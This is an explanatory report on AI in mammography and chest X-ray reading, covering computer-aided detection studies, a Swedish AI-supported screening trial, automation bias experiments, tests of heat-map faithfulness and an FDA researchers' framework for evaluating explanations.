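Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, paid $17.14 for each use of computer-aided detection in 2002 and $19.13 from March 2003, according to AuntMinnie's *U.S. increases CAD reimbursement* (2003). Radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001. By 2008 they used it for 74% of screening mammograms in Medicare, and national spending on it later exceeded $400 million a year.

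Three large studies then compared results with and without the marks in ordinary practice. NEJM Clinician summarises the second, which covered 1.6 million mammograms.

| Years | Comparison | Sensitivity without and with marks | Specificity without and with marks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1998–2002 | Seven facilities before and after installation | 80.4% and 84.0% (could be chance) | 90.2% and 87.2% |
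| 1998–2006 | 25 facilities that installed a system | No change | 91.9% and 91.4% |
| 2003–2009 | Digital mammograms read by 271 radiologists | 87.3% and 85.3% (could be chance) | 91.4% and 91.6% (could be chance) |

In the earliest study, biopsies rose by about a fifth after installation, from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms, while the number of cancers found hardly changed (4.15 and 4.20 per 1,000). Only 156 women in the group with marks had cancer, so the study could easily have missed a real improvement in sensitivity. The study of digital mammograms provides stronger evidence because it covered 625,625 examinations and 3,159 cancers. Radiologists in that study found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations both with and without the marks.

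In that study, 107 radiologists sometimes worked with the marks and sometimes without. Their sensitivity was lower with the marks (83.3%) than without them (89.6%). The radiologists may have relaxed when the computer left an area unmarked, or they may have used the marks on harder cases. The study cannot show which explanation is right because the cases were not assigned at random.

The main weakness of the marks was that nearly all were false. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD) of interval cancers at prior negative screening mammograms* describes a test on 120 old mammograms, 31 of them from women who later turned out to have cancer. The system marked the site of the cancer in 16 of those 31, but it also marked 73 of the 89 mammograms from women without cancer. With the marks, the sensitivity of 19 radiologists rose from 32.2% to 42.1%, and their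 false alarm rate rose from 16.9% to 23.9%. Cancer is far rarer in real screening, where radiologists saw nearly 2,000 false marks for every true one. A reliable reason for each mark might have helped them tell true marks from false ones, but none of these studies tested that.

In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot experiment on mammography, a senior radiologist warned the researchers that many colleagues had had bad experiences with computer-aided detection and might distrust newer AI as a result.

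### One reader or two

Two radiologists read every mammogram in Sweden's screening programme, as European guidelines recommend. This catches more cancers than a single reading, but it takes a lot of radiologists' time, and there are too few radiologists. A trial in south-west Sweden tested whether AI could pick out the mammograms that need a second reader. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes the method and analyses safety for the first 80,033 women in the trial.

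A computer randomly assigned each woman, after her mammogram, to the usual two readers or to the AI group. In the AI group:

1. The program gave the mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read it if the score was 1 to 9, and two did if the score was 10.
3. The radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10 they could also display marks on suspicious areas, but only after a first look without them.
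4. The radiologists decided whether to recall the woman for further tests, and could take difficult cases to a meeting.

About 92% of the women in the AI group had a single reader. Lång and colleagues expected the AI scores to influence the radiologists and designed the trial to use that influence. A low score was meant to make a radiologist more reluctant to recall a woman over a doubtful finding, and a high score was meant to make the radiologist look more closely.

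*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results, which cover 105,934 women. The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening. They tend to be more dangerous than cancers found at screening.

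| | AI group | Two readers without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists (first 80,000 women) | 46,345 | 83,231 |

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The trial's main aim was to rule out an increase of more than 20%, the most the researchers had decided in advance to accept in exchange for the saving in work. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more interval cancers, so the trial narrowly met that aim.

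The higher sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031) but should be interpreted cautiously, because sensitivity rises whenever screening finds more cancers, even ones that would never have caused harm. Based on the published rates, screening found roughly 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the other, a difference of about 80, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). Many of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, and finding them earlier may still help. Some may have been harmless. Reassuringly, sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are more likely to be harmless. The trial did not measure deaths.

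The clearest result is a 44.3% reduction in the number of readings radiologists did. At 50 readings an hour, the difference would occupy one radiologist for 4.6 months, though Lång and colleagues did not time the readings.

### What the remaining reader did

The trial had no group in which AI worked alone, but the safety analysis allows a rough estimate of what the radiologists contributed. Among the 39,996 women in the AI group, 2,875 had a score of 10. Radiologists recalled 416 of them and found cancer in 208. If the program had recalled all 2,875, it would have raised 2,667 false alarms, or 6.7% of the women in the group. The actual false-alarm rate was 1.5%, the same as with two readers and no AI.

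The radiologists contributed much less at the low end of the scale, where they read 30,464 mammograms with scores of 1 to 7 and found six cancers, about one for every 5,000 examinations. Those mammograms accounted for about two-thirds of all readings in the AI group. A programme under pressure could stop having radiologists read these mammograms and lose few of the cancers that screening now finds. No human would then have a chance to catch the cancers among them, and a double standard for error matters most in such cases.

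### Forgiving a radiologist but not a machine

For *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography in Sweden*, Viberg Johansson, Dembrower and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 women who attended screening at a Stockholm hospital in February 2023. The hospital was running a different trial, in which AI served as a third reader, so the women were discussing the use of AI on their own mammograms.

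They were much more willing to accept a missed cancer from a radiologist than from AI. They felt that making mistakes is human, but most expected technology in health care to make none. Two gave the better reason that a machine can repeat its errors across many women. A few said that neither people nor AI could be right every time.

This is more direct evidence of a double standard than most surveys of acceptable error provide, because the women compared a person and a machine making the same mistake. But the sample was only 16 women, and another 47 declined the invitation or did not take part. The interviewer also asked outright whether it would make a difference if a doctor or AI missed the signs, which may have prompted some of the women to find a difference.

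All of the women accepted AI as long as one radiologist took part in the first reading, and they also wanted a thorough evaluation and openness about when hospitals use it. They did not require AI to be free of errors, which would have ruled it out altogether. The trial met their conditions. Its invitations told women about the study, and a radiologist read every mammogram. The researchers also planned a safety check after 80,000 women, when they could have stopped the trial if the AI group's detection rate had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000, but the rate was 6.1.

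Only 127 of the first 80,160 women (0.2%) opted out. This shows that a programme can introduce AI without driving women away, but it is weaker evidence of their tolerance for machine error, because opting out took some effort, Swedes generally trust their health system, and nobody asked these women to do without a radiologist. The interviews also took place almost three years before the main results, so they cannot show whether evidence of good outcomes makes women more tolerant of machine error.

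The interviews give little support to the hypothesis that intolerance of machine error leads to demands for explanations. The women held the double standard, but they asked for testing and a human reader. The closest they came to asking for an explanation was wanting someone to evaluate how the AI selects images. Some said they didn't need details if health professionals had good reasons for using it.

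Lång and colleagues give other reasons for leaving the final decision to a radiologist. Doing so kept false alarms down and met established legal requirements while the law on AI reading alone was uncertain.

### When the suggestion is wrong

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how well radiologists resist wrong advice. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

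| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Drop (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

Even very experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were the most easily swayed when the false suggestion was too high, which in a clinic would lead to needless tests.

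The drops probably overstate the danger in practice. The experiment compared wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with no suggestion, so part of each drop comes from losing the help of a right suggestion. A wrong category also does not always mean a missed cancer, because neighbouring categories can lead to the same decision. As the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the system was simulated, so the figures do not apply directly to a real product.

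Later work suggests the effect is real, though its size varies. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an eye-tracking study in which radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly cleared a cancer, and they spent less time looking at those cancers. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study with only nine readers, found that false AI findings on brain scans strongly influenced inexperienced readers but made no difference to very experienced ones.

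Lång and colleagues saw no sign of harmful automation bias in the Swedish trial, because false alarms did not increase. Radiologists could still have missed cancers by trusting a low score too much. Interval cancers did not increase either, but the benefit of AI on some mammograms could have offset extra misses on others. The trial measured the net effect, which matters most to a screening programme and looks favourable so far. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists may come to rely on AI too heavily once it has a good record.

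### Whether the radiologists needed explanations

The Swedish radiologists had a risk score for each mammogram and marks on some of them. Each mark had its own score but no explanation of why the area was suspicious. In that respect little had changed since 1998. The trial therefore shows that a programme can cut its workload and keep its results at least roughly as good without such explanations, provided that the AI is accurate and a radiologist makes the decision. The trial covered one centre and one product, and most of the readers were experienced.

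Better accuracy probably explains much of why AI succeeded where the old marks had failed, but the studies also differ in other ways. The American ones looked at marks added to a radiologist's normal work, while the Swedish trial used AI to decide who needed a second reader and limited the marks to the riskiest 30% or so of mammograms. American radiologists also recalled about four times as many women to begin with.

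The trial cannot show whether explanations would have helped, because no group received them. About a fifth of the cancers in the AI group were still found outside screening, and explanations might have helped radiologists catch some of those. The ASCO Post reports that Dratsch has suggested teaching radiologists how AI systems reach their results, showing them the probability of each output and making sure they feel accountable. A little evidence suggests that explanations help. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* reports that radiologists did better at sorting suspicious areas into benign and malignant with such measures, but only four radiologists took part.

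Explanations might also help in conditions the trial didn't test. The researchers tested version 1.7.0 of the software on images from one make of mammography machine, and an update or a different machine could change its accuracy. Lång and colleagues propose more testing to deal with this. They are storing the trial's mammograms so that they can run new versions on them and compare the results with what happened to the women, and they say that any programme using AI needs to monitor its performance.

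Even the marks would benefit from more testing. A program can be right that a woman has cancer and still mark the wrong spot, which would send the radiologist to healthy tissue. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI) in reading screening mammography* (Zeng, Houssami and colleagues, 2024) reviewed seven studies of AI on real screening mammograms, only one of which had reported location errors.

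## Heat maps and the FDA researchers' test for explanations

When a heat map highlights the wrong part of an image, such as a mammogram, the fault may lie in the program that read the image or in the method that produced the map. Computer scientists have developed tests that help distinguish these faults, and in 2025 four FDA researchers proposed using them in a standard assessment of explanations in medical devices. Their proposal includes a test of faithfulness, which the FDA's transparency principles lack, but this test comes after a check of whether the map shows what experts expect.

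### How Grad-CAM and Ablation CAM work

An image network turns a picture into coarse grids of numbers. One of the chest X-ray models that Chapagai and colleagues tested converts an X-ray of 320 by 320 pixels into 1,024 grids of 10 by 10 cells. Each grid, called a channel, responds to a different pattern, such as an edge or a cloudy texture. The model averages the numbers in each channel and combines the averages into a score for each disease.

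Grad-CAM, a popular method, makes a heat map from these channels in four steps.

1. Choose the answer to explain, such as "pneumonia".
2. Give each channel a weight. The weight is the gradient of the score, which means how much the score would rise if the channel's values rose slightly.
3. In each cell, multiply every channel's value by its weight and add up the results.
4. Set negative totals to zero, stretch the grid over the image and colour it.

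In symbols,

heat in a cell = max(0, w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …),

where a₁ is the first channel's value in that cell and w₁ is its weight.

Ablation CAM differs in the second step, where it switches off one channel at a time, reruns the rest of the network, and sets that channel's weight to the fractional drop in the score.

Suppose a very small network has two channels. One responds to cloudy patches and has a value of 5 in a cell over the lung. The other responds to metal and has a value of 4 in a corner cell. All other values are zero, and the pneumonia score is 0.2 × 5 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6.

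- Grad-CAM uses the weights 0.2 and 0.9. The lung gets a heat of 1.0 and the corner gets 3.6.
- Ablation CAM finds that the score falls by 22% without the cloud channel and by 78% without the metal channel. The lung gets 0.22 × 5 = 1.1 and the corner gets 0.78 × 4 = 3.1.

Both maps correctly show that the network relies mainly on the metal. The two methods can disagree more in a complicated network, where removing a channel may have a very different effect from changing it slightly.

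Chapagai and colleagues point out that, for networks that average their channels in this way, adding up the totals from step 3 over the whole image gives the score, apart from constants. The map therefore shows where the evidence for an answer lies, but it doesn't independently check whether the answer is right. A confident false alarm is usually based on evidence in the chest too, so its map can look just like the map of a correct answer.

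### Randomising the model

A network's weights contain everything it has learned. Replacing them with random numbers erases what it learned about pneumonia, so a faithful heat map should change. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by comparing maps from before and after they randomised the weights. They randomised all the layers at once, then cumulatively layer by layer, then each layer on its own. In a second test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, which removed any real relationship between the images and the labels.

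Some methods produced much the same map regardless. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, names guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM as two that failed. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that judging maps by eye can be misleading and noted that visual appeal had often guided the design of these methods.

Neither failing nor passing a randomisation test is conclusive, though. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the result depends on the images. When the pictures contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps looked clearly different from those of a random network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the tests necessary but not sufficient, because a map can depend on the model's weights and still give the user no helpful information.

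### Deleting what the map highlights

The other common test covers the highlighted parts of the image, starting with the hottest, and reruns the model. If the map is faithful, the model's confidence should fall quickly. An insertion test instead starts with a blank or blurred image and restores the hottest parts first.

The tester must replace the deleted patch with something, and the choice of replacement can decide the result. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen tested seven methods on a network that reads breast MRI scans in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026). They removed patches in steps of 5% and measured the network's average remaining confidence, so a lower figure means a more faithful map. The table shows the two best methods and a control that removed patches in random order.

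| Replacement for each patch | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | Random order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.355 |
| White | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.409 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.476 |
| None (network ignores the patch) | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.512 |

Grad-CAM did barely better than chance when the test replaced patches with black. The black was darker than anything in a real scan, which probably disrupts the network's output whichever patch is blacked out. When the network processed the scan without the patches, the same maps did far better than chance. A manufacturer could therefore make a map look useless or quite faithful by changing how patches are removed. Poolpol and colleagues prefer leaving the patches out, but this works only for transformers, a type of network that processes an image as a set of patches. Their network classified only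 57% of scans correctly, so the ranking of methods may not hold for more accurate networks.

### Results on medical images

The first large comparisons on medical images mostly tested whether heat maps highlighted the disease. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* summarises two that used chest X-rays. Arun and colleagues (2021) applied eight methods to models for pneumonia and collapsed lungs, and concluded that heat maps need more scrutiny before anyone uses them in medical imaging. Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared seven methods with radiologists. Grad-CAM did best, but all seven differed significantly from the human benchmark.

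Chapagai and colleagues tested their own models on 520 findings, using radiologists' markings from the same kind of benchmark. The hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined in 57.5% of findings for one model and 38.1% for the other. When separate radiologists marked the most representative point, it fell inside the area 88.8% of the time. The models' results varied greatly by disease. The better model's maps located an enlarged heart 96.4% of the time on X-rays from the hospital that supplied the training data, but located thickening of the lung's lining only 5.3% of the time on X-rays from Hanoi.

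These scores measure plausibility, so they cannot show whether a map that misses the disease is unfaithful. Several recent studies have therefore tested faithfulness as well.

Chapagai and colleagues' maps passed the randomisation test. After the team randomised the final layer, the new maps had almost no correlation with the originals (0.03 for one model and −0.13 for the other). But the maps were worse than the model's confidence at identifying errors, as with the false alarms in Hanoi. In comparisons between a correct finding and a wrong one at the training hospital, the better model's map was more concentrated on the chest for the correct finding only 48% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

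In *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, Jaheen (2026) examined 1,345 mammogram images of cancers using three networks and three heat-map methods. In 94% to 99% of images, removing the most highlighted pixels first lowered the network's score more than removing the least highlighted first. This is a weak test, but it shows that the maps had some connection to what the networks used. But the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the cancer, or within 5 mm of it, in only 44% of images of dense breasts and 58% of the others.

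About half of that gap comes from differences between the cases. Cancers in dense breasts were more often calcifications, clusters of tiny specks that the maps located less well than solid lumps. Part of the rest may come from the networks relying less on the cancer in dense breasts, since their scores fell less there when Jaheen filled in the cancer with surrounding tissue. Some maps may therefore have pointed away from the cancer because the network was using something else.

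*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tested medical vision-language models, a newer kind of model that answers questions about images in words. It compared their heat maps with radiologists' outlines and with control boxes placed elsewhere on the image, then covered each of 256 patches in turn to see which ones affected the answer. Every vision-language model failed at least one of these checks, while ordinary chest X-ray classifiers passed them all.

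Heat maps are tested in so many ways that one manufacturer's is hard to compare with another's. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a review of 124 studies from 2019 to 2024, found that standard protocols for evaluating explanations in medical imaging were still scarce.

### The FDA researchers' four criteria

Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability*, set out to provide such a protocol. The four researchers, Lago, Zamzmi, Eich and Delfino, all worked at the FDA. They propose four criteria:

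- **Consistency.** Similar images should produce similar explanations. The test alters an image slightly, for example by adding noise or rotating it, and measures how much the map changes.
- **Plausibility.** The test measures, for example, how much the highlighted area overlaps the lesion that an expert would point to.
- **Fidelity.** This is their word for faithfulness. They suggest testing it by randomising the model and by deleting what the map highlights, or by trying the method on a transparent model whose reasoning is already known.
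- **Usefulness.** Doctors should work better or faster with the explanation than without it. Only a study with medical professionals can test this.

The results go on a scorecard, which also names the method, its intended users, the task and the known cases in which it fails.

To demonstrate the first three criteria, the team used 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a single lesion. With synthetic images, they knew exactly where each lesion was and could vary the radiation dose without exposing anyone. They had trained a lesion detector on lesions of 7 mm radius in fatty breasts, where it ranked every image with a lesion above every image without one. They tested it on lesions of 5 mm so that it would make some mistakes.

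The FDA researchers compared Ablation CAM with Eigen CAM. Eigen CAM draws the main pattern that runs through all the channels without measuring how any channel affects the answer, which was a reason to expect it to be less faithful than Ablation CAM.

| Criterion | Ablation CAM | Eigen CAM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Maps varied with radiation dose and rotation | Maps varied with radiation dose and rotation |
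| Plausibility | Higher overlap with the lesion | Lower overlap |
| Fidelity, after randomising layers | Map changed | Map changed |
| Fidelity, after masking the highlighted area | Map changed and accuracy fell | Map changed but accuracy held up |

The fidelity results are the most useful part of the demonstration because both methods passed the randomisation test. Masking showed that the detector's answers did not depend on the area that Eigen CAM highlighted. A regulator who accepted a randomisation test as proof of faithfulness would have missed this.

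Other parts of the demonstration are less convincing. In the team's example of a high-fidelity map, removing the highlighted area changed the map a great deal but left the detector's answer the same. Under a deletion test, an unchanged answer counts against the map. The consistency test included a 50-degree rotation, far more than a patient's slight movement. Lago and colleagues fault the maps for varying while the detector's accuracy stayed stable, but a detector can reach the same answer from different evidence, and a faithful map would then have to change.

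The framework is mixed evidence on whether regulators settle for plausible explanations. The FDA researchers want manufacturers to test whether explanations are faithful, mainly because there is evidence that untrustworthy information makes doctors perform worse. They also mention trust as a benefit of explanations, but they do not argue that machines should make fewer errors than people.

### Plausibility before fidelity

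Lago and colleagues say the order of the tests matters. Consistency comes first, then plausibility, fidelity and usefulness, and a method has to pass the first three before doctors try it. They check plausibility early because an implausible explanation "may lack meaningful insight, regardless of its connection to the model's internal mechanisms".

The pneumonia model that relies on a hospital's metal marker shows the problem with this. Suppose its manufacturer tries two heat-map methods. Method A is faithful and highlights the marker. Method B responds to the outlines of organs, so it highlights the lung regardless of which part of the image the model uses. The review *Advances in artificial intelligence for brain imaging and computer-aided diagnosis* warns that maps like B's can highlight large anatomical structures while the model uses scanner artefacts elsewhere.

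| Test, in the proposed order | Method A (marker) | Method B (lung) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Passes | Passes |
| Plausibility | Fails and is dropped | Passes |
| Fidelity | Not tested | Fails and is dropped |

If the fidelity test works, doctors never see method B's misleading map. But the manufacturer has also dropped the only map that revealed the shortcut, and has recorded two failed explanation methods rather than a dangerous model. The manufacturer could then sell the model without a heat map, as many makers do. The model would score well on X-rays from the hospitals that supplied its training data.

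The outcome is worse if the fidelity test is weak. Eigen CAM's maps changed after randomisation even though the detector did not need the area they highlighted. If method B had the same weakness and the manufacturer ran only a randomisation test, B could pass and go on to the study with doctors.

Testing fidelity first gives a better result. Method A passes and method B fails. When method A's map then proves implausible, the manufacturer already knows that the map is faithful, so the fault must lie in the model. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) also requires faithfulness first, so that doctors can use an implausible explanation to spot the model's errors.

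Jaheen's mammograms suggest that the problem could arise in practice. The networks seemed to rely less on the cancer in dense breasts, so an early plausibility check would have given those maps lower scores, even though they are the ones a manufacturer would most need to investigate.

### How much the order matters

Lago and colleagues recognize that a faithful map can be implausible. Their example is a model that tells sick patients from healthy ones by patient information in the background of the image. An explanation that highlights this information would score low on plausibility and high on fidelity, so they conclude that developers should evaluate the two independently. Developers who do so will see the shortcut. However, this advice is hard to reconcile with a sequence in which a method must pass one test before taking the next, and the paper does not explain what to do with a faithful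 map that has failed on plausibility.

The framework also sets no pass marks. Developers must choose and justify their own for each use, and Lago and colleagues accept that some may prioritize fidelity. A developer could therefore record a low plausibility score and carry on. This flexibility avoids the problem only if the developer already understands it, and a developer who wants to sell the model has little reason to look for problems.

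A better defence is that the framework is meant for explanations that doctors will see. A heat map of a metal marker does not help a doctor diagnose pneumonia, so there is no point in testing its usefulness in a clinic. Lago and colleagues distinguish doctors from developers, who use explanations to find and fix faults. But they also recommend the framework to developers and regulators, and both need to know about the marker before doctors use the model.

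Finding such faults takes work even when the heat maps are kept. *RoentMod* notes that experts have to look through large sets of them by hand. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes software that sorts the maps into groups, so that a reviewer can see patterns that a single average plausibility score would hide, such as a model treating one set of images differently from the rest.

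The main practical argument for testing in stages is that studies with doctors are expensive. This is a good reason to test usefulness last, but it does not justify testing plausibility before fidelity, because a computer can run both of those tests on existing images. A developer could run the first three tests on every method, report all the scores, and treat high fidelity with low plausibility as a warning about the model.

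The journal *Bioengineering* published a revised version, *Evaluating Explainability* (2026), in January. It still requires a method to pass the first three criteria before studies with doctors, although its discussion drops the 2025 version's statement that explanations with low scores on those criteria "need not proceed" to such studies. Its conclusion now calls the criteria a "hierarchy" to evaluate "in order". *Evaluating Explainability* also acknowledges that altering an image or a model can reduce accuracy for reasons unrelated to the model's reasoning, which weakens the fidelity test in the same way as Poolpol and colleagues' black patches. A disclaimer says that the article does not represent FDA policy.

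The FDA's imaging researchers have also released the *Vision Transformer Explainability Evaluator*, software that scores heat maps. It measures plausibility, fidelity and consistency separately, and its documentation doesn't specify an order for the three measurements or a passing score. A manufacturer that used it on the pneumonia model would get a fidelity score for method A's map even though the map was implausible. The software is optional. The FDA's *Regulatory Science Tools Catalog*, which includes it, warns that the agency has not qualified these tools or evaluated whether they suit any particular use.

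## Experiments with wrong advice: do explanations protect doctors?

A faithful heat map protects a patient only if the doctor notices that it looks wrong and rejects the program's answer. The US exemption for decision support software rests on a similar hope, that doctors who can review the basis for a recommendation will not simply follow it. A University of Michigan team led by Sarah Jabbour tested that hope in a randomised experiment published in *JAMA* in December 2023.

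### A pneumonia model that relied on age

The team recruited 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. The clinicians worked through nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly stop working properly. Each case gave the patient's symptoms, examination and laboratory results, and chest X-ray. For each case, they assessed three possible causes separately: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

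According to The Hospitalist, the first two cases came without AI, the next six with a model's predictions, and the last with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The model was reasonably accurate in three of the six AI cases, and the team had deliberately biased it in the other three. The team randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heat map alongside each prediction and 231 to see only the predictions.

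The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models. The team trained it to predict age but presented it as a pneumonia model, so it gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. Its heat map coloured the collarbones, chest bones and spine, because bone density falls with age. Some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it, even though the coloured areas were outside the lungs.

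This was close to the best case for explanations. The map looked implausible because the model was using irrelevant features, as when a map highlights a hospital's metal marker. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team considered these maps obvious and had expected clinicians to stop relying on the model when they saw them.

Without AI, the clinicians got 73.0% of assessments right (95% confidence interval 68.3% to 77.8%).

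| Model and display | Change from 73.0% (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sound model, prediction only | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Sound model with heat map | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps did 2.3 points better than those who did not, but the difference was not statistically significant (the confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). The heat maps may therefore have had no benefit, or they may have recovered more than half of the loss caused by the bias. They are very unlikely to have recovered all of it, even though they were designed to reveal the model's fault.

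Most of the loss came from diagnosing diseases the patients did not have. In a hospital, this could lead a doctor to give antibiotics to someone whose real problem is heart failure.

The cases without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness may have affected the comparisons with the baseline. But random assignment protects the comparison between clinicians with and without heat maps. The software read X-rays, which the US exemption excludes, so the experiment tests the reasoning behind the exemption rather than exempt software. A written rationale or a list of studies might also work better or worse than a heat map.

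### Whether doctors looked at the explanation

The clinicians may have ignored the heat maps, misread them, or understood them and trusted the model anyway. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% of them did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. A clinician unaware of this bias may mistake highlighting on the bones for a subtle sign of disease.

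Another experiment recorded where doctors looked. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, put 19 intensive-care doctors in a simulation suite with a mannequin, a monitor and a nurse played by a researcher. The doctors wore eye-tracking glasses while they chose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw a safe or unsafe AI recommendation next to four kinds of explanation, and could change their doses.

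The doctors looked at the AI screen more often when its recommendation was unsafe, an average of 962 times compared with 704 in safe scenarios. Nearly all of the extra looks were at the recommended dose. They looked at each explanation an average of 94 times in unsafe scenarios and 75 times in safe ones, but the study was too small to distinguish this difference from chance.

The doctors' final vasopressor doses were much further from the unsafe advice than from the safe advice (0.30 against 0.04 micrograms per kilogram per minute), but there was no such gap for fluid doses. The doctors may have rejected some unsafe vasopressor doses because the number looked wrong, which an intensive-care doctor can judge without an explanation. It is harder to tell from the number alone that a pneumonia score of 85% is wrong.

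### How much bias cancels the benefit

The Michigan results allow a rough estimate of how often a model can be biased before it stops helping. Suppose that bias affects a share *b* of a hospital's cases. The average change in accuracy is

(1 − b) × gain from the sound model − b × loss from the biased one,

which is zero when

b = gain / (gain + loss).

Without heat maps, the break-even share is 2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3), or about 20%. With heat maps, it is 4.4 / (4.4 + 9.1), or about 33%. For example, if bias affects 30% of 1,000 assessments, clinicians without heat maps gain about 20 correct answers on the unbiased cases and lose about 34 on the biased ones. Clinicians with heat maps gain about 31 and lose about 27, so the tool helps them slightly.

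Heat maps seem to make the tool more tolerant of bias, raising the break-even share from 20% to 33%, but more than half of that rise comes from the larger gain with the sound model. If heat maps had increased that gain without changing the effect of biased predictions, the break-even share would still have been 28%. The maps may have led clinicians to follow good predictions more often, which is useful but is not the protection that regulators hoped for.

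The break-even shares are very uncertain. Combining the smallest gain and the largest loss in the confidence intervals gives 3% without heat maps and 13% with them, while combining the largest gain and the smallest loss gives 42% and 58%. These combinations are extreme, but they show that the experiment cannot establish a safe limit.

An average can also hide harm to one group of patients. If a fifth of patients were over 80 and the model misjudged all of them, a hospital without heat maps would see no change in overall accuracy, because slightly better diagnoses for younger patients would offset much worse ones for older patients. The hospital would find this only by measuring accuracy separately for each age group.

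### Wrong advice from a machine or a colleague

Doctors also follow wrong advice when they think it comes from a person. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, accurate in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

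The radiologists showed algorithm aversion, rating the advice lower when they thought it came from AI. But the supposed source made no significant difference to diagnostic accuracy in either group of doctors. Wrong advice reduced accuracy sharply in both groups. In the two cases with wrong advice, 27.5% of the radiologists got both diagnoses wrong and 28.3% got both right. Among the other doctors, the figures were 41.7% and 17.3%.

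These radiologists' diagnoses suggest that they needed help resisting AI, although a regulator who asked for their opinion would conclude that they distrusted it and needed persuading to use it. Gaube and colleagues did not test explanations, but they found that doctors felt less confident about the diagnoses they got wrong. A warning that the program was also unsure might therefore have prompted them to look again.

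In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tested a simple explanation, a box around the suspicious area. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided whether each patient needed a CT scan for possible lung cancer. The first session had no AI. In the others, the researchers invented the AI results and made 12 of them wrong. They told the radiologists either that the hospital would keep the AI results on file or that it would delete them.

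| Session | Cancers missed when the AI wrongly said "normal" | False alarms when the AI wrongly said "abnormal" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI (same X-rays) | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The drop in missed cancers from 33.0% to 20.7% was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but it is hard to attribute to the boxes themselves, because the program drew them only on X-rays it called abnormal. The radiologists therefore saw no box on the cancers it had missed. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other X-rays saved effort, leaving more attention for those without boxes. Practice may also explain the drop, because the session with boxes always came last. The analysis covered only five radiologists and four missed cancers, so the difference amounts to two or three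 readings.

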